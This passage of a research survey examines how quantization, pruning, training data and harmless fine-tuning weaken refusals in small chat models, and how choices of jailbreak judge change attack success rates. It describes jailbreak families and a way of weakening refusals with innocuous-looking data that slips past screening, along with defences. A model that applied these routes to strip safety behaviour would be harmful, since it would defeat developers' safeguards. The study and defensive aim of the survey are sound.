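### Testing the rounding error itself

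*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) comes closest to explaining the disagreement. It tested whether refusals change because of the particular errors that rounding introduces or because any change of that size would affect them.

Kaya used three small models: Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B. In one test, the reply already began with eight tokens of a compliant answer, and the model had to continue it. In the other, the model received 400 jailbreak prompts and wrote each reply from the start.

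Simple 4-bit rounding had opposite effects on two of the models. Qwen2.5 3B continued into harmful content in 24.2% of cases, up from 18.0%. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. Qwen3 4B showed no significant change in either test.

To find the cause, Kaya built test models from this formula:

*test weights = W + a × E*

*W* is the original weights, and *E* is the rounding error in each weight. Setting *a* to 1 gives the 4-bit model, and setting it to −1 flips the sign of every error. Other test models had random errors of the same size, or the same errors shuffled within small groups of weights. The table shows the change from the original model in percentage points.

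| Version | Qwen2.5 3B, harmful continuations | Llama 3.2 3B, compliance with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rounding, 4 bits | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Random or shuffled errors, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Reversed errors | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |
| Simple rounding, 8 bits | +0.7 | −1.3 |

Random errors had almost no effect on average, although individual versions moved by several points. Reversing the errors reversed the direction of the change, and increasing *a* from −1 to 2 changed behavior steadily. The two reversed results are not significant on their own, but each differs clearly from the real 4-bit model's result. These results are strong evidence that the particular pattern of rounding errors caused both shifts.

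Studies of different quantized copies of a model can therefore disagree and all be correct. The number of bits per weight is a poor predictor of whether a copy becomes less safe. The Q4_K_M version of Qwen2.5 3B did not, but another 4-bit version with about the same number of bits per weight did.

The 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 3B also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak than the unquantized version did. It seems to have become more likely to refuse requests in that style, not better at recognizing harm.

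Kaya also found that the judge's label changed on 3% to 10% of prompts for the 8-bit versions in the first test, but the changes went in both directions and the overall rates hardly moved. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) gives an example of a model that refuses at 16 bits and complies at 4 bits. One such reversal is weak evidence that compression weakens refusals, because even a harmless change to the weights can produce it.

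The size of the shift in Qwen2.5 3B is less certain than its direction. The shift was 19.4 points by human labels, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4, but only 6.2 points by the judge's labels. The judge often missed harm in replies that reached the 128-token limit just as they began to comply. The human labels also all came from one person, Kaya.

The study doesn't explain Kadadekar's largest losses. In Kaya's jailbreak test, AWQ hardly affected Llama 3.2 3B and GPTQ made it comply 5.2 points less often, yet Kadadekar found that both methods cut its refusal rate on harmful requests by more than 20 points. Researchers would have to run both sets of quantized models on the same prompts to find out why the results differ.

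Nakka and colleagues blame quantization for the poor results of Phi-2, RedPajama and InternLM-2.5 on phones, but their baseline was the same quantized models without a filter. Without results from the full-precision originals, they can't tell whether quantization weakened the refusals or the models rarely refused to begin with.

A developer can avoid this problem by testing the original model and its quantized copy on the same harmful and harmless prompts. A standard quality check isn't enough. When Kaya applied only half of the rounding error to Llama 3.2 3B, the model's predictions on ordinary text barely changed, but its compliance with jailbreaks fell by 5.8 points.

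### Very low precision and the choice of model

Very low precision is riskier, at least in larger models. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) examined compression of the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, rather than compression of the weights. With an 8-bit cache, models of 7 billion parameters or more complied with 1% to 10% of the HarmBench prompts they had originally refused, compared with 50% to 96% at 2 bits.

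The choice of model can still affect refusal rates more than quantization does. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) compared five models on harmful medical requests. At 16 bits, their refusal rates ranged from 10.2% to 74.9%, a wider gap than quantization caused in any one model. The rate for Meditron 7B, which refused least often, fell to 7.3% at 4 bits.

All these studies quantized finished models. Developers can also simulate low precision during further training so that the model adapts to it. According to *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), earlier research more consistently links this approach to weaker safety. The extra training may be part of the reason, since even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals.

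### Pruning, sparsity and shared parameters

Pruning makes a model smaller by setting some of its weights to zero, usually those already closest to zero. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* reports that pruning weakened refusals more abruptly than quantization did, but the effect varied between models. Gemma 2 2B lost at most 2% of its safety when pruning removed 20% of its weights.

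Another technique, ProSparse, trains a model so that many of its activations are zero, which lets the device skip those calculations. Wang and colleagues compared MiniCPM 1B with a version trained this way. The average attack success rate fell from 43.8% to 37.6%, mostly because elaborate jailbreaks worked less often. On direct requests, the two versions differed by one question out of 70. The sparse model may be worse at following complicated prompts rather than better at refusing.

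Some models save memory by using the same weights in several layers. Yi and colleagues suggest that this may have weakened MobiLlama by changing the proportion of its weights that matter for safety. They didn't test the idea. Doing so would require training the same model with and without shared weights on identical data.

### The amount and choice of training text

Developers often train small models on far more text than their size would suggest. A common rule for making the best use of computing power is about 20 training tokens per parameter, or 60 billion tokens for a model with 3 billion parameters. Llama 3.2 3B was trained on 9 trillion tokens.

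In Wang and colleagues' survey, models trained on more text gave fewer harmful answers to direct requests. They were also better at resisting one of the methods that append an optimized string (a rank correlation of −0.52), but no better at resisting the method that combines an elaborate template with an optimized string.

Wang and colleagues suggest that models with broader training are less easily confused by unfamiliar input. That could explain the result for optimized strings, but it is less convincing for direct requests, which are in plain English. Developers who can afford to train on trillions of tokens can probably also afford more safety training, which would produce the same correlation even if the extra text had no effect.

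The choice of training text may matter more than the amount. Phi-3-mini, which Microsoft trained on 3.3 trillion tokens of carefully selected text, gave harmful answers to 14.3% of direct requests, compared with 27.1% for Llama 3.2 3B. But the two models also differ in design and safety training, and Wang and colleagues treat the comparison only as a reason to investigate further. They cite controlled research on larger effects of data selection, which found that changing the share of safety-related text in a model's initial training changed its resistance to jailbreaks.

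The seven TinyLlama chat models in the survey all have 1.1 billion parameters, but their rates of harmful answers to direct requests ranged from 47.1% to 72.9%. The second version had the lowest rate, and the final version, at 71.4%, was slightly worse than the first.

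## Loss of refusals after fine-tuning

Users often train an open model further after its developer releases it. A clinic might fine-tune one on medical questions, or a hobbyist on everyday instructions, without expecting to change how it responds to harmful requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning on common, harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, although less than harmful data does. They warned that even if a model's refusals are flawless at release, they may not remain so after a user fine-tunes it.

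People who fine-tune a model on harmful answers usually want to remove its refusals, but harmless data can also weaken them, and the person training the model may never notice.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper method that leaves the original weights alone and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, for each weight matrix *W* it modifies:

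*adjusted weights = W + s × (B × A)*

The constant *s* sets the strength of the change. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns holds about 16.8 million weights. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, together they hold about 131,000 weights, less than 1% of that number.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions and answers. The table shows how often the two models, neither of which is small, then gave harmful answers to the HEx-PHI question set.

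| Model | Before | 100 examples: full / LoRA | 5,000 examples: full / LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2% | 75.4% / 2.4% | 71.2% / 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.3% | 63.6% / 4.5% | 57.9% / 9.1% |

At least in Llama, LoRA prevented the loss of refusals after fine-tuning on 100 examples, but not on 5,000. The LoRA runs also used a different learning rate and batch size, so LoRA may not explain the whole difference in results.

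The full fine-tuning was unusually destructive. Llama's score on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, barely better than guessing. A user would probably notice that much damage, so the 75.4% figure is a poor estimate of the effect of careful customization.

Extra safety training before fine-tuning gave little protection. Guo and colleagues first trained Llama on 256 additional refusals, which brought its attack success rate to 0%. After full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the rate was 85.7%, higher than for the model without the extra refusals. A version trained on about 10,000 additional refusals had a rate of 59.6% after fine-tuning.

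### Which harmless data weaken refusals

Cao and colleagues made the widest comparison, fine-tuning eight chat models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on five harmless datasets. They used LoRA and trained each combination of model and dataset with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. They also fully fine-tuned two of the models on three of the datasets, for a total of 138 fine-tuned versions. Each run used 1,600 examples.

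Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca are instruction-style datasets, with varied requests and direct answers. The other two are task-style, with school mathematics problems in GSM8K and medical exam questions in MedQA. Cao and colleagues counted refusals as weakened if harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points, which happened in 84 of the 138 versions.

Among the LoRA versions, fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 24 runs, on Dolly in 21 and on Code-Alpaca in 18. Fine-tuning on GSM8K weakened them in only three runs, all with one 13-billion-parameter model, and on MedQA in none. The next table gives the range of harmful compliance across seeds for two of the models.

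| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B: LoRA | Llama 3.1 8B: full | Qwen3 8B: LoRA | Qwen3 8B: full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | – | 3.1% | – |
| Alpaca | 34–59% | 74–83% | 25–26% | 44–53% |
| Dolly | 34–58% | 54–84% | 25–32% | 41–50% |
| Code-Alpaca | 36–43% | 77–80% | 23–34% | 55–71% |
| GSM8K | 0.3% | not tested | 3–4% | not tested |
| MedQA | 1.0–1.4% | not tested | 1–4% | not tested |

The topic of fine-tuning data is a poor guide to how much it will weaken a model's refusals. Fine-tuning on Code-Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary programming requests, raised compliance with harmful requests in one version of Ministral 8B from 24.3% to 91.7%.

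The random seed used in fine-tuning also affects how often a model complies with harmful requests. Three versions of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on Alpaca complied with 34%, 47% and 59% of these requests, although only the seed differed. A user who tests one version and then retrains the model therefore has to test it again.

### A probe that stays fixed

Cao and colleagues used probes to test whether the weakened models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict one property from a model's hidden states.

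They trained probes on each original model to separate the two kinds of request, at the same two points that Zhao and colleagues had examined: the end of the request and the end of the chat template, just before the answer. They then froze the probes and applied them to the fine-tuned versions. A frozen probe works only if the fine-tuned model still stores the information in much the same way, whereas a newly trained probe might detect the distinction in a new form.

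The measure was how far apart the probe's scores for the two kinds of request were:

*separation = (mean score of harmful requests − mean score of harmless requests) ÷ spread of the scores*

*retention = separation after fine-tuning ÷ separation before*

A retention of 1 means the frozen probe separates the requests as well as it did in the original model. The values in the table are medians.

| What the probe read | Versions that kept their refusals | Versions with weakened refusals |
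|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, end of the request | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Harmfulness, just before the answer | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Harmfulness, just before the answer, with a newly trained probe | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Length of the request, just before the answer | 0.72 | 0.58 |

The value fell to 0.38 because, in the weakened versions, the gap between the average scores shrank to about 0.53 of its original size and the scores became about 1.3 times as spread out. Dividing 0.53 by 1.3 gives 0.41, close to the measured median. The gap shrank because the scores for harmful requests moved toward those for harmless requests, which stayed where they were. The harmful requests that the model went on to answer had the largest shifts in score.

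The probe for request length, in the last row of the table, is a control. It also does worse after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning generally disturbs the hidden states before the answer. But the harmfulness probe's performance dropped much more in the weakened versions, and it fell as harmful compliance rose (a rank correlation of −0.87).

### Why this counts against forgetting

One explanation for weakened refusals is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses an old ability while learning a new task. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) takes this view and adapts methods from continual learning, which aim to add new abilities without losing old ones. In its tests on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, attack success rates rose after training on mathematics, sentiment labels or code, and rose further when the data included harmful examples.

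The frozen probe's results are strong evidence that fine-tuning did not make these models forget which requests are harmful. Such forgetting should make the probe fail at the end of the request, especially in the most compliant versions, but retention at that point was at least 0.97 in all 138 versions, including the Ministral version that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. A model could still forget how to act on the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, and continual-learning methods might help preserve that ability.

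A probe can't show that a model uses the information the probe reads. The length probe also worked well, though nobody thinks models refuse requests because they are long. Cao and colleagues did not alter the hidden states to see whether refusals returned, so the change before the answer might accompany the loss of refusals without causing it. The timing is consistent with a causal role, since median retention had already fallen to 0.50 after 25 of the 200 training steps, when harmful compliance had risen by less than half of its eventual increase.

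The probes may also have learned the style of particular question sets. On harmful and harmless requests from other sources, median retention in the weakened versions was still higher at the end of the request (0.84) than before the answer (0.46), but the distinction at the request was not perfectly preserved.

Role-play produces a similar internal pattern without changing the weights.

### A fragile last step

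Guo and colleagues argue that refusal depends on a narrow route from the model's internal representation of harm to the first words of its response, and that harmless fine-tuning disrupts this route. They tested an older explanation, gradient conflict, which holds that certain harmless examples push the weights in directions that undo safety training. If that were the cause, leaving those examples out should preserve the refusals.

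Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict did not prevent the loss of refusals. The model gave harmful answers to 52.7% of the questions, compared with 76.2% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. When the researchers ranked the examples by a second method, the rate was 66.7%. Avoiding conflict can reduce the damage, but random drift in the weights is enough to cause most of it.

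To locate the weak point, the researchers measured how strongly a small change in the weights could affect the model's refusals. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, this sensitivity had risen by a factor of 11.2 in one part of the final layer. The same measure for science questions had risen by a factor of only 1.2. They conclude that refusals are easier to disrupt than knowledge.

They also copied hidden states from the model that refused into the fine-tuned one. Copying the final layer's state restored 96.9% of refusal words' original margin over compliant ones. This is only weak evidence about where the damage occurred, because the final state almost completely determines the first word. Copying it would restore the refusal even if the damage had occurred in a much earlier layer.

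Another test forced answers to start with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". This lowered the attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model that had received about 10,000 extra refusals, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the one that had received 256. The models could evidently still produce a refusal. But an opening apology makes a refusal likely after almost any request, so the test would need to include harmless requests to show whether the models still recognized harm.

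### When training against over-refusal spreads

The routing explanation concerns where refusals fail, but it doesn't predict which training data will weaken them. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the change in the model's behavior matters more than the content of the examples. If a model tends to refuse some harmless requests, training it to answer them teaches it to replace refusals with answers, and it can then do the same with harmful requests.

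The researchers tested two small models and one larger one after fine-tuning them with LoRA. A judge scored the models' responses to harmful AdvBench prompts from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). The table shows the average scores.

| Training data | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: ordinary Alpaca instructions | 1.04 | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| Harmless: requests chosen for their resemblance to harmful data | 1.20 | 1.04 | 1.59 |
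| Harmless: requests made more likely to draw a refusal | 2.56 | 2.08 | 2.82 |
| Harmful requests with harmful answers | 4.74 | 4.59 | 4.64 |

The third kind of data did far more damage than the other harmless data, though much less than openly harmful data. Llama Guard flagged none of these examples as harmful, so a service that only screens training data for harmful content would let them through.

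Fine-tuning a model on harmless prompts that it initially refuses does not always make it stop refusing harmful ones. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B initially refused more than 90% of the prompts in each of two harmless training sets. One set had a simple surface pattern that the model could learn to ignore. After training on that set, 5% of the model's responses to harmful prompts lacked a refusal phrase, compared with 69% after training on the other. Training seems to weaken refusals of harmful prompts only when the model can't learn the training examples through a shortcut like ignoring that pattern.

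This is awkward for developers who want to reduce over-refusal, because the obvious method is to train the model to answer the harmless requests it refuses. But the FalseReject experiment by Zhang, Xu and colleagues showed that such training need not weaken proper refusals. It used base models and answers that contrasted safe and unsafe readings of each request, whereas Wang, Hu and colleagues used plain answers and models that had already learned to refuse. The studies differ in too many ways to identify the decisive factor, but the comparison suggests that it is better to teach the model both the safe and unsafe readings.

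The share of harmless requests likely to draw refusals also matters. When these requests made up 10% of a 1,000-example training set, 11% of responses to harmful prompts lacked a refusal phrase. This rose to 94% when they made up the whole set, with most of the increase coming above a 70% share.

Safety offset learning doesn't easily explain the results of Cao and colleagues. Llama 3.1 8B refused only about 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions in Wang, Hu and colleagues' tests, so fine-tuning on Alpaca would give the model few refusals to unlearn. Alpaca may instead teach a general habit of starting every answer directly, while mathematics problems teach a narrower format, but neither study tested this.

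Fine-tuning on Alpaca also had different effects in the two studies. It raised harmful compliance in Llama 3.1 8B to at least 34% in one study but barely changed the harm score in the other, by Wang, Hu and colleagues. They used a cleaned version of Alpaca, a lower learning rate and smaller LoRA matrices, any of which could have preserved the refusals.

### Tests below 5 billion parameters

There is less evidence on small models, and some of it is contradictory. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B with LoRA, once on ten harmful examples and once on harmless mathematics problems. The next table compares their AdvBench results with those of Wang, Hu and colleagues, who counted any response without a refusal phrase as a successful attack.

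| Type of data | Training data | Small model | Attack success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | GSM8K mathematics | Gemma 2 2B | 42% |
| Harmless | GSM8K mathematics | Llama 3.2 3B | 3% |
| Harmless | Dialogue summaries | Llama 3.2 3B | 2% |
| Harmless | Ordinary Alpaca instructions | Llama 3.2 3B | 4% |
| Harmless | Requests made likely to draw a refusal | Llama 3.2 3B | 94% |
| Harmful | Ten harmful examples | Gemma 2 2B | 72% |

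A small model can therefore lose most of its refusals after very little training on harmful data. The effect of harmless data is less clear, because after training on the same mathematics problems, the rate was 42% in one small model and 3% in the other.

Differences between the models may explain some of the conflicting results, but differences in method probably do too. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K and reported attack success rates of 34% to 39% on three question sets, while Cao and colleagues found 0.3% for the same model and dataset. The results for MedQA conflict in the same way, with 33% to 38% in one study and 1.0% to 1.4% in the other.

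Other details make the Gemma result uncertain. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri give no attack success rate for Gemma 2 2B before fine-tuning, so the size of the loss of refusals is unknown. Their attack success and refusal rates always add up to 100%, with no separate category for the incoherent responses common in small models. Their exact-match scores on GSM8K are also higher than their accuracy scores, although exact match is supposed to be the stricter measure.

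In the Qwen3 series, fine-tuning on instruction-style data raised harmful compliance to between 23% and 34% in the 8-billion-parameter model and to between 13% and 22% in the 32-billion-parameter model. The gap may not be due to size, because the two models went through different safety training, so it is weak evidence that even smaller models would lose more refusals. Llama 3.2 3B kept nearly all its refusals after training on Alpaca. Nobody has yet run the frozen-probe test on a small model, so it isn't known whether a small model that loses its refusals still separates harmful requests from harmless ones internally.

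### Protecting refusals during fine-tuning

RefusalGuard, the method that Asif and Mohammadi Amiri propose, tries to keep new learning away from the parts of a model's hidden states that control refusal. It first identifies a few refusal directions in the original model. During fine-tuning, it leaves the weights alone and learns small edits to the hidden states, with a penalty on any part of an edit that lies along those directions:

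*total loss = task loss + λ × (size of the edit along the refusal directions)²*

A larger *λ* protects refusals more strongly but limits how much the model can adapt to the task. The table compares RefusalGuard with LoRA and with two other methods that train hidden states for safety, all on Gemma 2 2B. Accuracy is on GSM8K.

| Method | After ten harmful examples: attack success / accuracy | After harmless mathematics: attack success / accuracy |
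|---|---|---|
| LoRA alone | 72.3% / 65.6% | 42.0% / 78.0% |
| Circuit Breaker | 31.2% / 62.1% | not tested |
| RepBend | 18.2% / 59.8% | not tested |
| RefusalGuard | 1.9% / 55.2% | 5.0% / 74.3% |

After harmless training, RefusalGuard prevented most of the harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. When the training data included harmful examples, it lowered accuracy by more than 10 points. A test on Llama 3.1 8B suggests that the protection comes from the penalty. Raising *λ* from zero to 0.1 reduced the attack success rate from 41% to 12%, while average task performance fell by less than a point. The researchers did not report false refusals, so some of the protection could come from the model refusing too much.

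Changing the training objective is another option. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared six objectives under LoRA, including supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They scored the models on five kinds of jailbreak, so their rates can't be compared with rates for direct requests.

The two alternatives that stood out were inoculation prompting and odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO). Inoculation prompting adds an explicit instruction to misbehave to some training prompts, so that the model associates bad behavior with that instruction and not with prompts in general. ORPO combines supervised fine-tuning with a term that favors safe answers over unsafe ones. After training on 800,000 tokens of GSM8K with inoculation prompting, Llama 3.1 8B had an attack success rate of 9.3% and a mathematics accuracy of 73.5%. With ORPO, the attack success rate was slightly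 lower, at 8.7%, but accuracy was only 60.0%.

Inoculation prompting and ORPO showed a benefit only in longer training. With 25,000 tokens, results for five models, including Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B, depended mainly on the model. By 400,000 tokens, results had begun to group by training objective, and these two methods gave the best combinations of safety and accuracy. Averaged over all training lengths, however, inoculation prompting did no better than supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K in Llama 3.1 8B (10.1% against 8.5%). ORPO also differed from supervised fine-tuning in more than its objective, because it received examples of unsafe answers to avoid.

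### Restoring refusals afterwards

Further training can also restore refusals lost in fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues found that, after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, training on ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Most ability scores changed little, but one version of Llama 3.1 8B lost 10.6 points on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions.

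The researchers did not check whether the repaired models refused harmless requests, which could be a serious drawback. Wang, Hu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 harmless requests, all paired with the same refusal sentence. The model then refused every harmful and harmless prompt. When the training data contained 154 different refusals, the model still refused 66.5% of harmless requests, compared with 3% before training. This training was much more extensive than a repair with ten examples and used refusals of harmless requests, but both methods produced an attack success rate of 0%.

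## How responses are labelled, and how the label changes the result

An attack success rate is the share of responses that a judge labels as successful attacks. People can label a few hundred responses, but most studies have thousands, so they use a keyword rule, a trained classifier or a general language model with written instructions. All three label fluent answers and plain refusals fairly well, but have more trouble with the garbled text, loops and half-refusals that small models often produce.

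### Three kinds of judge

A keyword rule searches a response for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. The rule takes very little compute and always gives the same result, but it doesn't check whether the response is harmful. It therefore counts gibberish as a successful attack and an apology followed by harmful instructions as a refusal.

Yi and colleagues encountered the first of these errors in their survey. Some small models gave responses unrelated to the prompt, which noticeably inflated the attack success rate under rule-based matching, so the researchers switched to Llama Guard 3. They did not report how much the rate was inflated, so there is no way to correct the keyword-based rates in other studies, such as Nakka and colleagues' results on phones.

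A trained classifier is a model that developers have fine-tuned on labeled examples to classify responses. The HarmBench classifier, which Wang and colleagues used, outputs only 1 for unsafe or 0 for safe, so even garbled text has to get one of those labels. Llama Guard labeled TinyLlama's meaningless text harmless, while the HarmBench classifier labeled all of Dolly's highly repetitive jailbreak responses harmful. Wang and colleagues also warn that automated judges may miss harm that a person would recognize in messy output.

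WildGuard labels refusal and harm separately, which helps with half-refusals. But its harmful label also covers responses that only begin to comply or that repeat the request, as *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) points out. It could therefore label a weak model's response harmful when the model has only repeated the question.

A general model can apply whatever labels its instructions describe. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* gave Qwen3 30B the instructions from StrongREJECT, which combine three judgments into one score:

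*score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness − 2) ÷ 8*

Refusal is rated 1 or 0, and the other two qualities are rated from 1 to 5. A score above 0.5 counts as a successful attack. A vague, repetitive answer rated 2 for both qualities scores 0.25, so this judge is less likely than a keyword rule to count such an answer as a success. Half-refusals, in which a model apologizes and then gives detailed, convincing instructions, are harder to score. They get 0 if the judge marks them as refusals and 1 if it doesn't.

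The choice of judge model matters too. In the same study's separate test of general answer quality, three models rated answers from 1 to 10 before and after errors were added to the reasoning. The errors lowered the average rating by 1.1 points when Llama 2 7B was the judge and by 4.5 when Qwen3 8B was. The test did not involve harmful content, but it suggests that two models can apply similar instructions very differently.

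### The same attacks under three judges

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* also applied all three kinds of judge to eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B. None of these models is small. Each attack used the same 50 AdvBench requests. The table shows success rates averaged over the three models.

| Attack | Keyword rule | Trained classifier | Instructed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
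| Nested fiction | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation was the most successful attack according to the keyword rule and the classifier, but the least successful according to the instructed model. One reason is that in 31 of 50 Vicuna responses checked, the model had only translated the request back into English, without an apology or an answer.

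The classifier counted far more successes than the instructed model for translation but none for nested fiction, so it is not simply stricter. It may handle stories badly. Without human labels for each response, the study could not establish which judge was right. Some attacks also produced several responses per request, and the judges did not always assess the same one.

The order of the models was more stable than the order of the attacks. Vicuna had the highest average rate under all three judges.

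### What the agreement figures leave open

Wang and colleagues chose the HarmBench classifier partly because it agrees with human labels 93.19% of the time. HarmBench tested models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, so the human-labelled responses probably contained little of the garbled text that MobiLlama or Dolly produces. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may make errors on borderline or low-quality responses.

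A classifier can agree with people on most responses but have a high error rate on one kind of text. Suppose 10% of responses are garbled and the classifier labels the rest correctly. It could then mislabel 68% of the garbled responses and still agree with people 93.19% of the time.

Errors spread evenly across responses would still distort the results for models that rarely give harmful answers. If a model gives harmful answers to 2% of requests and the classifier mislabels 6.81% of all responses, safe and harmful alike, the measured rate is about 8.5%. Most of the answers labelled harmful would actually be safe.

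Cao and colleagues report a higher figure, but it measures agreement between two automated judges, which can make the same mistakes when they follow the same instructions. Qwen3.8 27B and Gemma 4 31B agreed on whether an answer complied in 98.7% of 32,256 cases. The answers came from seven chat models and their LoRA versions, all with at least 8 billion parameters.

Raw agreement can be high by chance as well. Two judges that each label a random 2% of responses harmful would agree about 96% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

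*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

The judges agreed far more often than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.96. For the fully fine-tuned models, whose answers were less fluent, agreement fell from 98.7% to 93.3% and kappa fell to 0.86. One version of Llama 3.1 8B complied with 79.9% of harmful requests according to one judge and 73.3% according to the other. The lower agreement is a good reason not to apply the 98.7% figure to small models that often produce broken text.

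The labels given to small models' responses also depend on the judge. Shaik and colleagues' two judges gave opposite labels to 11% of responses. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita used a second judge, GuardReasoner-8B, on harmful prompts that the first judge had counted as refused. It labelled 24.1% of the original responses from Qwen3.5 0.8B harmful, compared with 3.8% for the 2B model and 0.2% for the 4B model. Some of the difference between the judges may come from sampling several responses per prompt, since a model can refuse most of the time and comply once. Responses that refuse and then help anyway could also explain it.

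Jaiswal and colleagues had people check some of their judge's labels, corrected the mistakes and used the corrections to improve the judge's instructions. This probably made the labels better, but they didn't report how often the judge agreed with people on new responses, so the remaining error rate is unknown.

### Why two surveys disagree about the same models

Yi and colleagues got very different direct-request rates from Wang and colleagues for several of the same models. Both groups generated the responses in much the same way, so the most likely causes are differences in the questions and the judges. Wang and colleagues' set includes 20 questions about legal, medical, financial and government matters. The last column of the table gives the lowest rate each model could have on the other 50 questions, assuming that it answered all 20 harmfully.

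| Model | Yi and colleagues: average (range over five sets) | Wang and colleagues | Lowest possible rate on the other 50 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.0% (1.0–5.4%) | 21.4% | 0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 1.4% (0–4.4%) | 14.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.8% (0–2.1%) | 14.3% | 0% |
| MobiLlama 1B | 21.0% (15.8–30.0%) | 64.3% | 50% |
| MobileLLaMA 1.4B | 30.8% (22.0–42.6%) | 77.1% | 68% |

For the first three models, the advice questions could account for the whole gap. Llama 3.2 1B gave 15 harmful answers, all of which could have been to these 20 questions. By the calculation above, evenly spread classifier errors would explain only about a third of its gap. Yi and colleagues' results also show that the choice of questions affects the rate of harmful answers even when the judge stays the same. MiniCPM 1B, for example, gave harmful answers to 5.0% of the XSTest questions and 24.6% of the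 StrongREJECT questions.

The advice questions cannot explain the results for MobiLlama and MobileLLaMA, because without those questions both models' rates in Wang and colleagues' survey would still be higher than on any of Yi and colleagues' five sets. The remaining questions may have been harder to refuse, or the surveys may have used different versions of the models. The difference may also come from the judges. Both models often produce poor text, which Llama Guard tended to label harmless and the HarmBench classifier may have labelled harmful.

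Wang and colleagues' five extra question sets were AdvBench, a 50-question selection from it, StrongREJECT, JailbreakBench and SORRY-Bench. Yi and colleagues had also used AdvBench and StrongREJECT, so the surveys can be compared on the same questions. With Llama Guard as the judge, Llama 3.2 1B had rates of 1.2% and 1.3% on those two sets. If its rates with the HarmBench classifier were about the same, the questions would explain most of the gap between the surveys, whereas rates near 20% would suggest that the gap came from the choice of judge.

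Wang and colleagues present the extra results as a heatmap. They conclude only that the same families were weak or strong on every set, which fits either explanation of the gap.

They also found that their 70 questions gave results closest to SORRY-Bench's, with similar average rates in most of the four broad areas. This is good evidence that the 70 questions are not unusual for a set of this kind. But SORRY-Bench has its own section on unqualified advice, so the match doesn't show that the questions are as plainly harmful as AdvBench's. Rescoring one set of saved responses with both judges would separate the effects much better.

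### How well 70 questions can rank models

Sampling error is too small to explain the gap between the surveys, but it makes many rankings within a survey unreliable. In Wang and colleagues' survey, Phi-3.5 mini gave harmful answers to 14 of the 70 direct requests, or 20%. If the questions are treated as a random sample, the usual approximation gives this 95% interval:

*20% ± 1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 70) = 20% ± 9.4 points*

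The interval runs from 10.6% to 29.4%. The Wilson interval, which is better suited to small samples, runs from 12.3% to 30.8%. About 25 of the 59 small models had measured rates between 10.6% and 29.4%, so the order among them means little. MobileLLaMA 1.4B, at 77.1%, is clearly worse than all of them.

Wang and colleagues ran each question five times. This can reveal variation between runs, but it does not narrow the interval, because the interval reflects the choice of questions.

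When two models answer the same questions, comparing them question by question can sometimes be more precise than comparing their totals. Gemma 2 2B gave 8 harmful answers and Phi-3.5 mini gave 14. If Phi-3.5 mini failed on the same 8 questions and 6 others, the models differ on 6 questions, all in Gemma's favor, and a split this one-sided would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If they failed on entirely different questions, the split would be 14 to 8, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 29% of the time. Researchers therefore need to publish the label for every question, not just the totals.

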